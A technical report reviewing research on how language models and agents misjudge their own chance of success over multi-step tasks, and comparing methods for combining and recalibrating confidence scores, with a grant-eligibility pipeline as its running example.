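In the chains, the overall confidence came from multiplication. A model can also estimate it directly, by forecasting partway through a task how likely it is to succeed. Lin and colleagues tested this on 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. Qwen2.5-32B had at most six steps, and at each one it could search for an article or give its final answer. It also stated, at every step, the probability that its final answer would be right.

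| Step | Runs still going | Average forecast | Runs that ended with a right answer | Gap, in points | Gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49.0% | 65.7% | −16.6 | −7.2 |
| 2 | 299 | 63.4% | 65.9% | −2.5 | −2.7 |
| 3 | 256 | 84.2% | 68.0% | +16.3 | +1.4 |
| 4 | 55 | 62.4% | 34.5% | +27.8 | +26.3 |
| 5 | 29 | 55.9% | 27.6% | +28.3 | +31.6 |
| 6 | 15 | 45.3% | 13.3% | +32.0 | +41.4 |

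The model was too cautious at the first step and overconfident from the third step on. Of the 300 runs, 201 ended at the third step. In longer runs, the model lowered its average forecast from 84% at step 3 to 45% at step 6, but the success rate fell faster. The average forecast minus the success rate was 38 percentage points higher over the last three steps than over the first two (95% confidence interval, 25 to 51 points). The figures for the later steps come from only 55 questions, of which 15 reached the sixth step.

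The ECE over all 954 forecasts is 0.125, but this single score doesn't show that the errors change direction. Lin and colleagues then recalibrated the forecasts with isotonic regression, a standard method that replaces each stated confidence with the success rate observed at similar confidences. The ECE fell to 0.028, which looks almost perfect, but the gaps at the last three steps hardly shrank, and two of them grew. One correction can't work at every step because the same stated confidence corresponds to different success rates at different steps. An average forecast of 63% was about right at step 2, while a nearly identical average at step 4 was 28 points too high.

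Calculating the ECE separately for each step doesn't reliably show the problem either, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can get a high ECE by chance in small groups. Lin and colleagues simulated a forecaster that was calibrated at every step, and the ECE at its worst step was typically 2.2 times its overall ECE. Qwen's ratio was 2.3, so it isn't evidence of a fault. The change shows up only when the analyst keeps the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy.

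The forecasts also had a poor Brier score of 0.251, about the same as always stating 50%. The table implies an overall success rate of 63% across the 954 forecasts, and stating that figure every time would have given a better score of 0.234.

Lin and colleagues compared Qwen's forecasts with a simple rule that predicts success from the step number alone. The rule had a better Brier score (0.228) and a lower ECE (0.046). Qwen's forecasts were slightly better at separating successes from failures, with an AUROC of 0.59 compared with 0.56 for the rule. AUROC is the chance that a forecast from a successful run is higher than one from a failed run, and guessing gives 0.5.

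None of these differences is well established. Lin and colleagues made twelve comparisons with the step-number rule. Five were significant individually, but only two remained so after correcting for the number of tests, and neither concerned the model's own forecasts. The results also depended on how the researchers calculated the uncertainty. When they refitted the rule for every simulated resample of the data, its apparent advantage in calibration was no longer significant. They therefore treat these comparisons as descriptive.

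### A more accurate model with worse calibration

Qwen2.5-32B is an older, mid-sized model, so Lin and colleagues repeated the test in August 2026 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini answered 72% of the same questions correctly, compared with 66% for Qwen, and usually needed fewer steps. But its forecasts had an ECE of 0.248, about twice Qwen's. They were too high at every step, by 24.5 points early on and 61 points late in the run, although the late figure comes from only 13 forecasts.

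Gemini's forecasts still separated right from wrong answers better than the step number did, and this difference remained significant after correction. A grants officer with such a model could therefore use its confidence to choose which files to double-check, but shouldn't read "90%" as a 90% chance of being right.

Developers can't assume that a more accurate model will be better calibrated than the one it replaces. But this result comes from one model on one set of questions, so it doesn't show that more accurate models are generally worse calibrated.

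### Longer tasks

Most HotpotQA runs took about three steps. To test longer runs, Lin and colleagues used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent acts and observes the result for up to 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts at 134 games, and Llama-3.1-8B made 416.

In the table below, "early" means the first two steps on HotpotQA and the first ten on ALFWorld. "Late" means steps 4 to 6 on HotpotQA and steps 41 to 50 on ALFWorld. A positive gap means the forecasts were too high.

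| Model and task | Runs that succeeded | ECE of forecasts | Early gap, in points | Late gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 0.125 | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | 0.248 | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 0.209 | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 0.650 | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four combinations of model and task had forecasts that were far too high late in the run, but they differed at the start. Llama's average late forecast was 83 points above its success rate, so the forecast averaged at least 83% and at most 17% of those runs succeeded.

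ALFWorld includes a planner that calculates how many actions remain before the goal. Lin and colleagues counted a step as right if it didn't move the agent further from the goal, which let them measure how strongly the steps depend on one another. Because each model played most games several times, they could compare attempts at the same game without the game's difficulty affecting the result.

For Qwen, the correlation between getting a step right and having got all earlier steps right was only 0.035 under a lenient standard. It rose to 0.40 under a strict standard, where a step was right only if it brought the agent closer to the goal. For Llama, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero under the lenient standard and 0.27 under the strict one.

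Even the weak correlation mattered over many steps. By the lenient standard, multiplying Qwen's accuracies gave a 49% chance of getting all of the first 20 steps right, but the true figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the true figure was 27%. As in the chains, dependence made the product too low, so dependence can't explain why the forecasts were too high.

Overconfidence in single steps doesn't seem to explain the overconfidence about the whole task either. At all 50 steps, both models' confidence in the current step was too low. Qwen's was 22.5 points too low early in the run and 31 points too low late in the run, when its forecasts for the whole task were 42 points too high. This finding depends on the lenient standard, which counts nearly every step as right. If a step had to make progress to count as right, the same confidences might be too high. Even then, the forecast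 for the whole task need not follow from the step confidences, because the model stated that forecast directly.

The more likely explanation is that the models didn't allow for how little time they had left. Successful runs tend to end early, so most runs still going at step 41 will fail. With Qwen, the easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. The step number alone therefore predicted success fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.533 for Qwen's forecasts. This difference remained statistically significant after correction.

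Llama's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.293, so they tended to be higher in runs that failed. Recalibration with isotonic regression couldn't fix this because it never reverses the order of the forecasts. It changed every forecast to 11%, the average success rate across all steps. The recalibrated forecasts had an ECE below 0.001 but couldn't distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

Lin and colleagues conclude that agents often recover from a mistake but use too many of their limited steps doing so. In 201 of Qwen's 512 runs, at least one step set the agent back, and the first such step came about a third of the way through on average. Qwen's stated confidence in that step averaged 86%, so it gave little warning of the mistake. The agent later recovered in 60% of these runs but succeeded in only 10%. Subtracting these runs from the totals implies that about 78% of the runs without a setback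 succeeded. Some of this difference in success rates may also arise because agents make more mistakes in harder games.

These long runs all come from one simulated environment and two fairly small open models. Lin and colleagues also had to discard three of the sixteen batches of Llama runs because the planner took too long, which may have removed some awkward situations. They don't claim their results hold for agents in general.

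### Stopping before the evidence is complete

A pipeline can also be overconfident without stating a confidence level, by answering before it has found the information it needs. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, using eleven models from 2024 and 2025. The models answered chemistry questions that required one to four linked facts, or "hops". They could search up to five times, choosing after each search whether to continue or answer.

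Astaraki and colleagues called a run overconfident if the model had too little evidence and made fewer searches than the question had hops. They counted the evidence as too little if the search results covered less than 80% of the hops or supported less than 60% of the model's interim statements. They called a run underconfident if the model kept searching after it had enough evidence.

GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, GLM 4.6 and Grok 4 Fast became overconfident more often as the number of hops rose, and GPT-5 did so most. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large and both versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to search longer than necessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent.

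Part of the rise in overconfidence with the number of hops follows from how overconfidence was defined. Every run had to include at least one search, so a run on a one-hop question could never count as overconfident. A run on a two-hop question could count only if the model stopped after one search, but a run on a four-hop question could count if it stopped after one, two or three. The definition can't explain the differences between models, since it was the same for all of them. However, Astaraki and colleagues tested each model only on questions it had failed to answer from memory, so each model had a different set of questions.

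Overconfident runs, which stopped searching too early, still gave the right answer 61.5% of the time, compared with 74.2% for runs that stopped at a suitable point and 73.2% for those that searched too long. The 13-point difference may exaggerate how much stopping early reduces accuracy, because only the other two groups include one-hop questions.

The HotpotQA results are consistent with this. The counts at each step imply that 43 runs ended after two steps, which leaves room for only one search before the answer. About 23 of them, or 53%, were right, compared with 77% of the runs that took three steps. The sample is small, and the questions may have differed in difficulty. But together with the poor results of the longest runs, these figures suggest that confidence should be lower when a run is unusually short or unusually long.

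The model sometimes found all the evidence and still answered wrongly. For 87% of the wrong answers that Astaraki and colleagues examined, the text the model had retrieved contained the right answer. The model had instead picked another substance, given a vague description or merged several candidates. A confidence figure based only on whether each search succeeded would not account for these errors. The grant pipeline avoids this problem because ordinary code joins its subanswers.

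### Whether reasoning first improves confidence

All of these pipelines rely on a model's judgment of its own work. That judgment might improve if the model reasons step by step before stating its confidence. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*. They showed the model a question and an answer it had already given, then asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, with and without reasoning first. Because the answer was fixed, any improvement came from a better confidence estimate.

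| Method | ECE, trivia and general questions | ECE, school maths | AUROC, trivia and general questions | AUROC, school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated at once | 0.420 | 0.322 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Confidence stated after reasoning | 0.342 | 0.223 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Reasoning helped on both kinds of question, most clearly in separating right answers from wrong ones, which the model could barely do without it. But the ECE was still 0.22, which is larger than the ECE of the single answers in the chains, and even that smaller error was enough to make the product of four confidences unreliable.

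Training the model to judge its answers helped more, though not always on new material. Jenane and colleagues trained one version on trivia and general questions with a reward based on the Brier score. Its ECE fell to 0.157 on those questions but was 0.333 on maths, slightly worse than without training. Another version learned to match calibrated estimates of how much the model's repeated answers varied, and its ECE was 0.072 on the trivia and general questions and 0.032 on maths. The model in a grant pipeline might learn to judge its answers about charity status but remain overconfident about income, so a developer needs to test each kind of premise.

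Li and colleagues report that eight open models remained very confident after reasoning through maths problems, with an average ECE of 0.35 for stated confidence. That average is hard to interpret because some of the confidence scores based on the probabilities of the generated words had almost the same ECE whether a model solved 80% of the problems or 14%. This is most likely because the researchers scored equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. If so, the result shows that the models often trusted wrong solutions, but not how overconfident they would be in ordinary use. The researchers also did not compare these results with the same models answering without reasoning.

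The chemistry study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, but the comparison covers when the model stopped searching, not the confidence it stated. The model tended to search too long in both modes, and its accuracy was 86.1% with reasoning and 84.5% without.

None of these studies varied how long a model reasoned about the same question. Comparing a model's long answers with its short ones wouldn't isolate the effect of length, because models may write more when a problem is hard, just as agents take more steps on hard tasks. Lin and colleagues warn that output length distorts many tests of confidence in this way. A fair test would have to make the model reason for different lengths on the same questions.

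### Finding the cause in a particular pipeline

The experiments suggest two main causes of overconfidence. When a pipeline multiplies stated confidences, small overstatements on each premise compound into a large one in the final answer. When a model forecasts its own success directly, it can fail to lower the forecast enough as a run goes badly. Correlated errors don't explain the overconfidence in either case, since in both cases where Lin and colleagues measured a clear effect, correlation raised the true success rate above the product of the accuracies.

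A developer can check for the first cause by replacing each stated confidence with that call's measured accuracy and multiplying again. If the new product is close to the share of verdicts that staff found correct, as it was in the chains, the stated confidences were too high. If the product is still much too high, the calls may be less accurate on live applications than they were in testing, or the joining step may be introducing errors.

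To check for the second cause, the developer can group the forecasts by the number of steps already taken and compare each group's average forecast with its success rate, keeping the sign of the difference. This helps only when run length varies. The grant pipeline always makes five calls, so the number of steps can't be used to distinguish one application from another. If a model reads the five subanswers and states an overall confidence, the developer has to compare that confidence directly with the results of checked verdicts.

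## Methods for computing one confidence figure for the whole answer

A developer needs a confidence in each subanswer and a rule for combining those confidences to compute one figure for the whole answer. The rules differ widely in what they assume about how errors depend on one another and in how many checked answers they need, from none to hundreds.

### Getting a confidence for each subanswer

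The easiest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, but the number is usually too high. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, compared 15 methods on 12,000 factual questions. When a question had only one correct answer, Llama 3.1 70B was right 48% of the time but stated an average confidence of 95%. The average fell to 64% when the researchers asked for it in a separate query after the model had answered. A developer can also ask in several ways and combine the replies. *DirEAG* (2026) describes a method that learns from checked maths answers how much weight to give each reply. This method was better calibrated than plain averaging in most settings.

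A model's internal probabilities are another source. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculate a probability for every possible next token. For a yes-or-no question, the developer can read off the probability of "yes". The developer can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "true". This method, called P(True), gave an average of 79% on the same one-answer questions.

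Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, and predictable wording can be false. Once a model has written "so the applicant is a charity", the word "yes" is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning was wrong. The values may also barely differ from one problem to the next. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), one measure gave all 300 problems a confidence between 0.802 and 0.818, largely because of how the researchers had rescaled it. Token probabilities aren't available for many leading commercial models.

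The developer can instead ask the same question ten or twenty times and count how often the answers agree. On the questions with one correct answer, agreement gave an average confidence of 51%, close to the actual accuracy of 48%. The method fails when a question has several correct answers. A model asked to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache answered correctly in 18 of 20 samples, but the correct answers were split between acetaminophen and ibuprofen, so the confidence came out at 0.3. Across questions with six correct answers, accuracy rose to 62% while agreement fell to 36%. Wang, Ni and colleagues fix this by adding up the probabilities of the different answers sampled.

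Each grant question has only one right answer, so the main danger there is repeating the same misreading, which produces full agreement on a wrong answer.

If staff have checked some subanswers, the developer can correct the confidences before combining them. Such corrections usually work on *log-odds*, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and −2.2 at 10%. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, use a formula called beta calibration:

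corrected log-odds = a × ln(p) − b × ln(1 − p) + c

The three constants come from the checked answers. If a and b are 1 and c is 0, the stated confidence doesn't change. If a and b are both 0.63 and c is 0, a stated 97% becomes 90%.

### The running product and the weakest step

The running product multiplies the confidences as the subanswers come in. It needs no checked answers, and it is correct if each confidence is correct and the errors are independent given the information behind the confidences.

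*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to judge whether an agent has completed its task by multiplying confidences in subclaims. A language model reads the record of the finished run and splits the claim "the agent succeeded" into subclaims that are each necessary and together sufficient. For a bug fix, these might be that the reported bug is gone and that no new one has appeared. The model then lists evidence for and against each subclaim and notes anything the agent did not check. A separate call assigns a confidence to each subclaim, and the program multiplies these confidences.

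King and colleagues tested this on about 2,100 runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. On all three sets of tasks, the product had a lower ECE and Brier score than the alternatives, which included asking a model directly for one overall confidence. Describing the same procedure in a single prompt worked less well, so the separate calls and the multiplication evidently matter. The best version cost 4 to 7 cents per estimate.

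In the four-question chains that Lin and colleagues tested, the product was far too high because the model was overconfident in single answers. The newer method has the advantage that its calls assess each claim against evidence from a finished run. They can also give lower confidence figures when a document is badly scanned, which probably makes the independence assumption less harmful.

A product can also be about right by accident. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a wrong ten-step answer with 80% confidence in every step. The product is 11%, which is suitably low, although 80% was too high for each step. A model trained only to get the product right can therefore remain overconfident about each step. The product is this low only because the chain is long, and with three such steps it would be 51%.

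The weakest-step rule uses the lowest confidence among the subanswers as the confidence in the whole answer. It needs no checked answers. If the confidences are correct, the probability that every subanswer is correct can't be higher than this figure and is usually lower, so the rule usually gives too high a confidence. For example, it gives 90% whether there are five subanswers at 90% or fifty.

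The 2025 study also trains models with this rule. Because the reward depends on the lowest number, training encourages the model to give its lowest confidence to the step most likely to be wrong. The lowest number is therefore useful for showing an officer which subanswer to check first, but it is a poor estimate of the chance that all five are right.

### A network in which any failed step fails the whole

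A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain events, with arrows showing which events depend on which and a table of conditional probabilities for each event. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026) built one for a pipeline with a planner, an evaluator that judges whether there is enough evidence, and a generator that writes the answer. Each stage is either "OK" or "FAIL". The table for the whole run sets the probability of success to 1 if all three stages are OK and to 0 otherwise.

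The confidence in the generator comes from P(True). For the other two stages, the researchers sample the output again and measure how much the new samples differ in meaning from the original. If the network has no arrows between the stages, its result is the product of the three confidences.

GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.1-Nano were tested on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

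| Questions | Model | ECE of the generator alone | ECE of the network | Brier score of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.250 | 0.138 | 0.202 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.274 | 0.112 | 0.179 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.370 | 0.481 | 0.483 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.423 | 0.494 | 0.482 |

On StrategyQA, the network greatly overestimated the chance of failure, and its Brier scores were nearly twice the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50% would get. In its table of probabilities, any failed stage makes the answer wrong. But a yes-or-no answer can easily be right after a bad plan, and a high score for differences between samples doesn't prove that the plan was bad. Donaldson and colleagues attribute the better calibration on HotpotQA to that dataset's difficulty, which brought the true failure rate closer to the network's high estimates. Estimates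 this high might be poorly calibrated for a stronger model.

A developer could replace the zeros in the table with measured success rates, but would need enough checked runs for each combination of failures. For an "eligible" verdict on a grant, the zeros are correct. The network could then help by representing a shared cause. With an added event for document quality and arrows from it to all the subanswers, it would give the right joint probability for the ten premises that share one document.

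### Pooling several answers to the same question

If two models check the same premise, multiplying their confidences makes no sense, because agreement between them should raise the confidence. Pooling in log-odds handles this case. For two models that agree, with confidences c₁ and c₂, the developer adds the log-odds and converts the sum back to a probability:

pooled confidence = c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂))

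If two models both output "yes" at 80% confidence, their combined confidence is 94%. If they disagree, the pipeline takes the more confident answer and subtracts the smaller log-odds from the larger to get the combined confidence. For example, a "yes" at 90% and a "no" at 70% combine to a "yes" at 79%.

The formula treats the two answers as independent evidence. Elahi and colleagues tested it on debates in which two models answered, read each other's reasoning and answered again. A model's second answer replaced its first only if its confidence had risen by more than a set amount. They calibrated the inputs, but the pooled confidence was still too high, so they multiplied the total log-odds by a discount w, fitted on a separate set of checked answers.

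Across 30 pairs of models and several variants of the method, the best discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 cases, with a median of 0.65. At that median, two "yes" answers at 80% combine to give 86%. If the second model only repeated the first, the right discount would be 0.5, which would leave the figure at 80%. Discounting lowered the average ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 when the confidences came from token probabilities, and from 0.112 to 0.063 when the models stated them. It hardly changed the ranking of the answers.

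The discount works the same way as *temperature scaling*, a standard correction that multiplies log-odds by one constant. It would therefore also correct overconfidence that was not caused by the models sharing evidence. All the debates had two models and one round, and larger groups would need a new discount.

In a grant pipeline, pooling should combine only checks of the same premise. For example, the developer can pool two checks of charity status and then multiply the pooled figure by the confidences in the other four premises. Pooling across the five premises would be a serious mistake, because five confidences of 90% would pool to 99.998%, while their product is 59%.

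### Calibrators trained on the whole run

A developer who has runs whose results have been checked can also train a small statistical model to predict success. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) calculates 48 features from the token probabilities of an agent's run. These describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, how high it is at the first and last steps, and how long the run is. *Logistic regression* then multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability of success. One version drops features that contribute little.

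The method learns from the outcomes of whole runs, so it doesn't assume independence, but it needs those outcomes and access to token probabilities. The table compares the smaller version with the model's stated confidence and with temperature-scaled token probabilities from the last step. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, GPQA contains hard science questions, and HLE is an even harder exam.

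| Test | ECE, stated | ECE, last step scaled | ECE, calibrator | Brier, stated | Brier, last step scaled | Brier, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.196 | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.139 | 0.102 | 0.523 | 0.258 | 0.213 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.436 | 0.031 | 0.531 | 0.278 | 0.090 |

The calibrator's low Brier score on HLE overstates how well it separated successes from failures. Its AUROC there was only 0.64, not much better than chance. It probably learned mainly that success was rare. If one run in ten succeeded, always stating 10% would also give a Brier score of 0.09. Some of the labels are also wrong, because another language model judged which answers were right, and it agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time.

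Simple models suit this task because checked runs are scarce. With 100 to 400 runs from SimpleQA, the logistic calibrator had lower and steadier errors than neural networks and other more flexible methods.

Calibrators gave mixed results on tasks they weren't trained on. One trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly better than one trained on HotpotQA (0.082). On GPQA, however, its ECE was 0.304, compared with 0.102 for a calibrator trained on GPQA. One trained on multiple-choice exam questions had an ECE of 0.504 on HLE. Zhang and colleagues also trained a general calibrator on seven collections and applied it to GAIA, a test of planning and tool use. Its ECE of 0.118 was the best of those they tried, but its Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 that comes from always giving 50% confidence.

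### Passing uncertainty from one step to the next

In some pipelines, a later step depends on the answer to an earlier one and inherits its uncertainty. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, estimate this by sampling. At each step the model produces ten possible decisions, the program picks one at random, and the run continues from there. The whole process produces ten complete runs. The uncertainty of a run is:

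sum over steps of (the step's own uncertainty + inherited uncertainty) / a correction for length

The method measures a step's own uncertainty by its entropy, which is how spread out its possible answers are. The step also inherits uncertainty from earlier steps, and inherits more when the alternatives sampled there differed more from the decisions the program picked. The method doesn't need answers already checked for correctness, and it allows for dependence between steps.

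On tasks in a Linux operating system, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.77 over five models, compared with 0.75 for the best of seven simpler measures. On StrategyQA the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. AUROC measures only how well UProp's score ranks runs. The score isn't a probability, so a developer still needs runs with checked outcomes to convert it into a figure such as "80% likely to be right". Running each question ten times also takes a lot of compute, and is impractical if a run changes something in the real world.

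Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, pass on a probability for each possible answer and revise it when new evidence arrives. The core of the update is a weighted average:

new probability = (1 − α) × inherited probability + α × probability based on the new evidence

Suppose the first step gives a 70% chance that the applicant is a charity, and the estimate based on a page from the official register is 10%. If α, the weight on the register estimate, is 0.8, the new figure is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 22%. A trained component can set α for each case and adjust the individual answers further.

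LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of model and task, from 0.62 to 0.85, and used 71% fewer tokens than UProp on average. The comparison favours LProp because LProp trains on checked answers and UProp doesn't. LProp also needs the model's *hidden states*, the numbers a model computes internally before choosing each word, so it can't be used with models available only through a text interface. It may need retraining if the model changes. The main results measure accuracy and ranking, so they don't show whether answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

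The five grant calls don't see one another's answers, so they inherit no uncertainty and neither method offers much there.

### Fitting the final figure to past outcomes

The simplest strong option is to compute any reasonable overall figure and then correct it using verdicts that staff have checked. The developer needs to know only whether each verdict was right, so staff can stop checking an "eligible" verdict as soon as they find one condition that fails. The correction doesn't assume that errors in the subanswers are independent, because the outcomes of past verdicts already reflect any dependence between them.

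Suppose staff check a random sample of 200 "eligible" verdicts, which the developer uses to fit the correction. They later check a second sample of 200 to test it. Suppose also that the confidences follow one of three patterns, each equally common in both samples.

| Confidence in the five subanswers | Product | Weakest step | Verdicts per sample | Right in the first sample | Right in the second sample |
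|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 99% | 95% | 99% | 100 | 88 | 85 |
| Four at 99%, one at 80% | 77% | 80% | 60 | 42 | 45 |
| All at 90% | 59% | 90% | 40 | 20 | 18 |

The weakest-step rule gives the last pattern higher confidence than the middle one, but verdicts in the last pattern were right less often. Five moderately doubtful steps reduced accuracy more than one step with greater doubt. Multiplying the steps' confidences ranks the patterns correctly, but the resulting figures are too high.

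Temperature scaling corrects the product with one number. The value that best fits the first sample is 0.67, which changes 95%, 77% and 59% to 88%, 69% and 56%. The developer could instead replace each product with the share of verdicts with that product that were right in the first sample, which gives 88%, 70% and 50%. The methods score as follows on the second sample.

| Method | ECE | Brier score |
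|---|---|---|
| Weakest step | 0.175 | 0.221 |
| Product | 0.084 | 0.179 |
| Product with log-odds multiplied by 0.67 | 0.055 | 0.173 |
| Share right in the first sample, for each pattern | 0.040 | 0.171 |
| 75% for every verdict | 0.010 | 0.193 |

The constant 75% is the overall share of answers that were right in the first sample. Its low ECE again doesn't help in choosing which files to double-check, because it gives every file the same confidence. The weakest-step rule has a worse Brier score than the constant.

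In tests by Zhang and colleagues, temperature scaling, which fits a single number, lowered the ECE of last-step token probabilities on GPQA from 0.424 to 0.139, not far from the 48-feature calibrator's 0.102. But temperature scaling can't move a confidence from one side of 50% to the other, which probably explains why the ECE on HLE was still 0.436 after scaling. High confidences there would have had to fall well below 50%. Adding a second number that shifts all the log-odds up or down removes this limit.

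*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports an average confidence of 77% halfway through long agent runs, though only 31% of those runs succeeded. A correction of this kind could lower the 77%, but it would leave the runs ranked in the same order, so it couldn't help a developer choose which to stop.

The correction is uncertain when few verdicts have been checked. If 15 of 20 are right, the true rate could plausibly be from 53% to 89%. With 150 of 200, the range narrows to between 69% and 80%. Dividing the sample into groups widens the range again, to between 35% and 65% for the 40 verdicts whose confidences were all 90%. The sample must also be random. If staff check only the files that look doubtful, the correction will be too pessimistic for the rest.

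The correction can fail when the task changes, as the calibrators did when Zhang and colleagues applied them to new tests. It can also fail when the application form, model or instructions change, so the developer should check a fresh sample after each change.

The old correction can be wrong for chains of a different length, even if each call is as accurate as before. Suppose the calls state 99% confidence but are independently right 97.5% of the time, which gives the 88% seen for five premises in the first sample. With twenty premises, the product of the stated confidences is 82%, and the old correction lowers it to 73%, but the true figure is 60%. The developer can avoid this error by fitting a correction for each length, or by correcting each call's confidence before multiplying.

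### Choosing a method for the available data

The sample sizes below are rough. Developers should test whichever method they choose on verdicts that weren't used to fit it, and compare its Brier score with that of a constant prediction.

| Checked data available | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Product of confidences from separate calls, each based on cited evidence | Useful for ordering files, but the percentage is untested |
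| 20 to 50 verdicts | Overall share right, stated with its range, plus the product for ordering files | Gives every verdict the same figure |
| 100 to 200 verdicts | Product corrected with one or two numbers | Needs refitting when the task, model or number of premises changes |
| Hundreds of subanswers for each call, but few whole verdicts | Correct each call's confidence, then multiply | Can miss the effect of errors with a shared cause |
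| Two models' answers on one premise, with some checked | Log-odds pooling with a fitted discount | Covers one premise, so the product is still needed for the verdict |
| 100 to 400 runs of varying length, with token probabilities | Logistic calibrator on features of the run | May fail on new kinds of task |
| 500 or more checked questions, with access to hidden states | LProp, if later steps revise earlier answers | May need retraining for each model |

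## Checking whether the probabilities fit together

A developer needs answers that staff have checked to correct a confidence figure against past outcomes, but can test whether a model's probabilities are consistent without them. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 70% chance of being a registered charity and, in a separate call, an 80% chance of meeting all five conditions. At least one of those figures must be wrong, because every applicant that meets all five conditions is a registered charity.

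### The conjunction fallacy in people

The *conjunction fallacy* is judging "A and B" more likely than A alone. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) made it famous with a description of Linda, a woman who studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined antinuclear demonstrations. *Introduction to Cognitive Science* (Rapaport, 2007) reproduces the task, which was to rank eight statements about her by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is both a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

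In a version with only those two statements, 85% of people judged the second more likely, according to Charness, Karni and Levin (2010). The rate was similar with more statements on the list or a different character. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people judging probability by resemblance. Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but adding a detail to a statement can never make it more probable.

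People also overestimate the probability of conjunctions when there is no story to mislead them. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice between two bets. They could bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting each marble back before the next draw, or on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. Most preferred the first bet, even though it wins 48% of the time (0.9⁷) and the second wins 50%. People probably start from the 90% for a single draw and don't lower it enough. Someone who did the same with five independent grant premises, each 90% likely, would put the probability of the verdict well above the correct 59%.

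Critics of the Linda problem argue that when "bank teller" appears next to "bank teller and feminist", a reader may take the first to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. Ranking the second higher then breaks no rule of probability. Tversky and Kahneman checked for such a misreading in a similar task, in which physicians judged how likely a patient was to have various symptoms. Their follow-up question, quoted by Collins in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, asked whether the physicians had taken the named symptom to be the patient's only one or one among several. Of 62 physicians, 60 chose "one among several". Another 24 discussed their answers as a group and didn't defend them. Most seemed surprised and dismayed at having made an elementary error.

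That is good evidence that misreading doesn't explain the physicians' answers. Wording still matters, since far fewer people make the error when the question asks how many people out of 100 fit each statement. In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, Charness and colleagues found that the error was significantly less common when people had a mild incentive to answer correctly, and much rarer when they could consult others, especially in groups of three. Charness and colleagues therefore doubt that the fallacy has much effect on real economic decisions.

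### Early results on language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all of which newer models have since replaced. They used 24 pairs of events, such as a random day in England being rainy and being cold. In separate prompts, the models gave probabilities for each event, for both together, for at least one of them, and for combinations such as "B but not A". Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers in sums that must equal zero if the probabilities are coherent, for example:

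P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

In people, the first sum is close to zero on average and the second is clearly positive. The models followed the same pattern, with sums near zero when there were as many plus terms as minus terms, too high when there was one extra plus term, and higher still when there were two.

Zhu and Griffiths propose that each answer is a compromise between an underlying probability and the middle of the scale. Suppose every stated probability equals 0.8 times the underlying one, plus 0.1. In the first sum, the added 0.1s cancel out. In the second, the two plus terms add an extra 0.2 and the minus term takes away 0.1, so the total is 0.1 for any pair of events.

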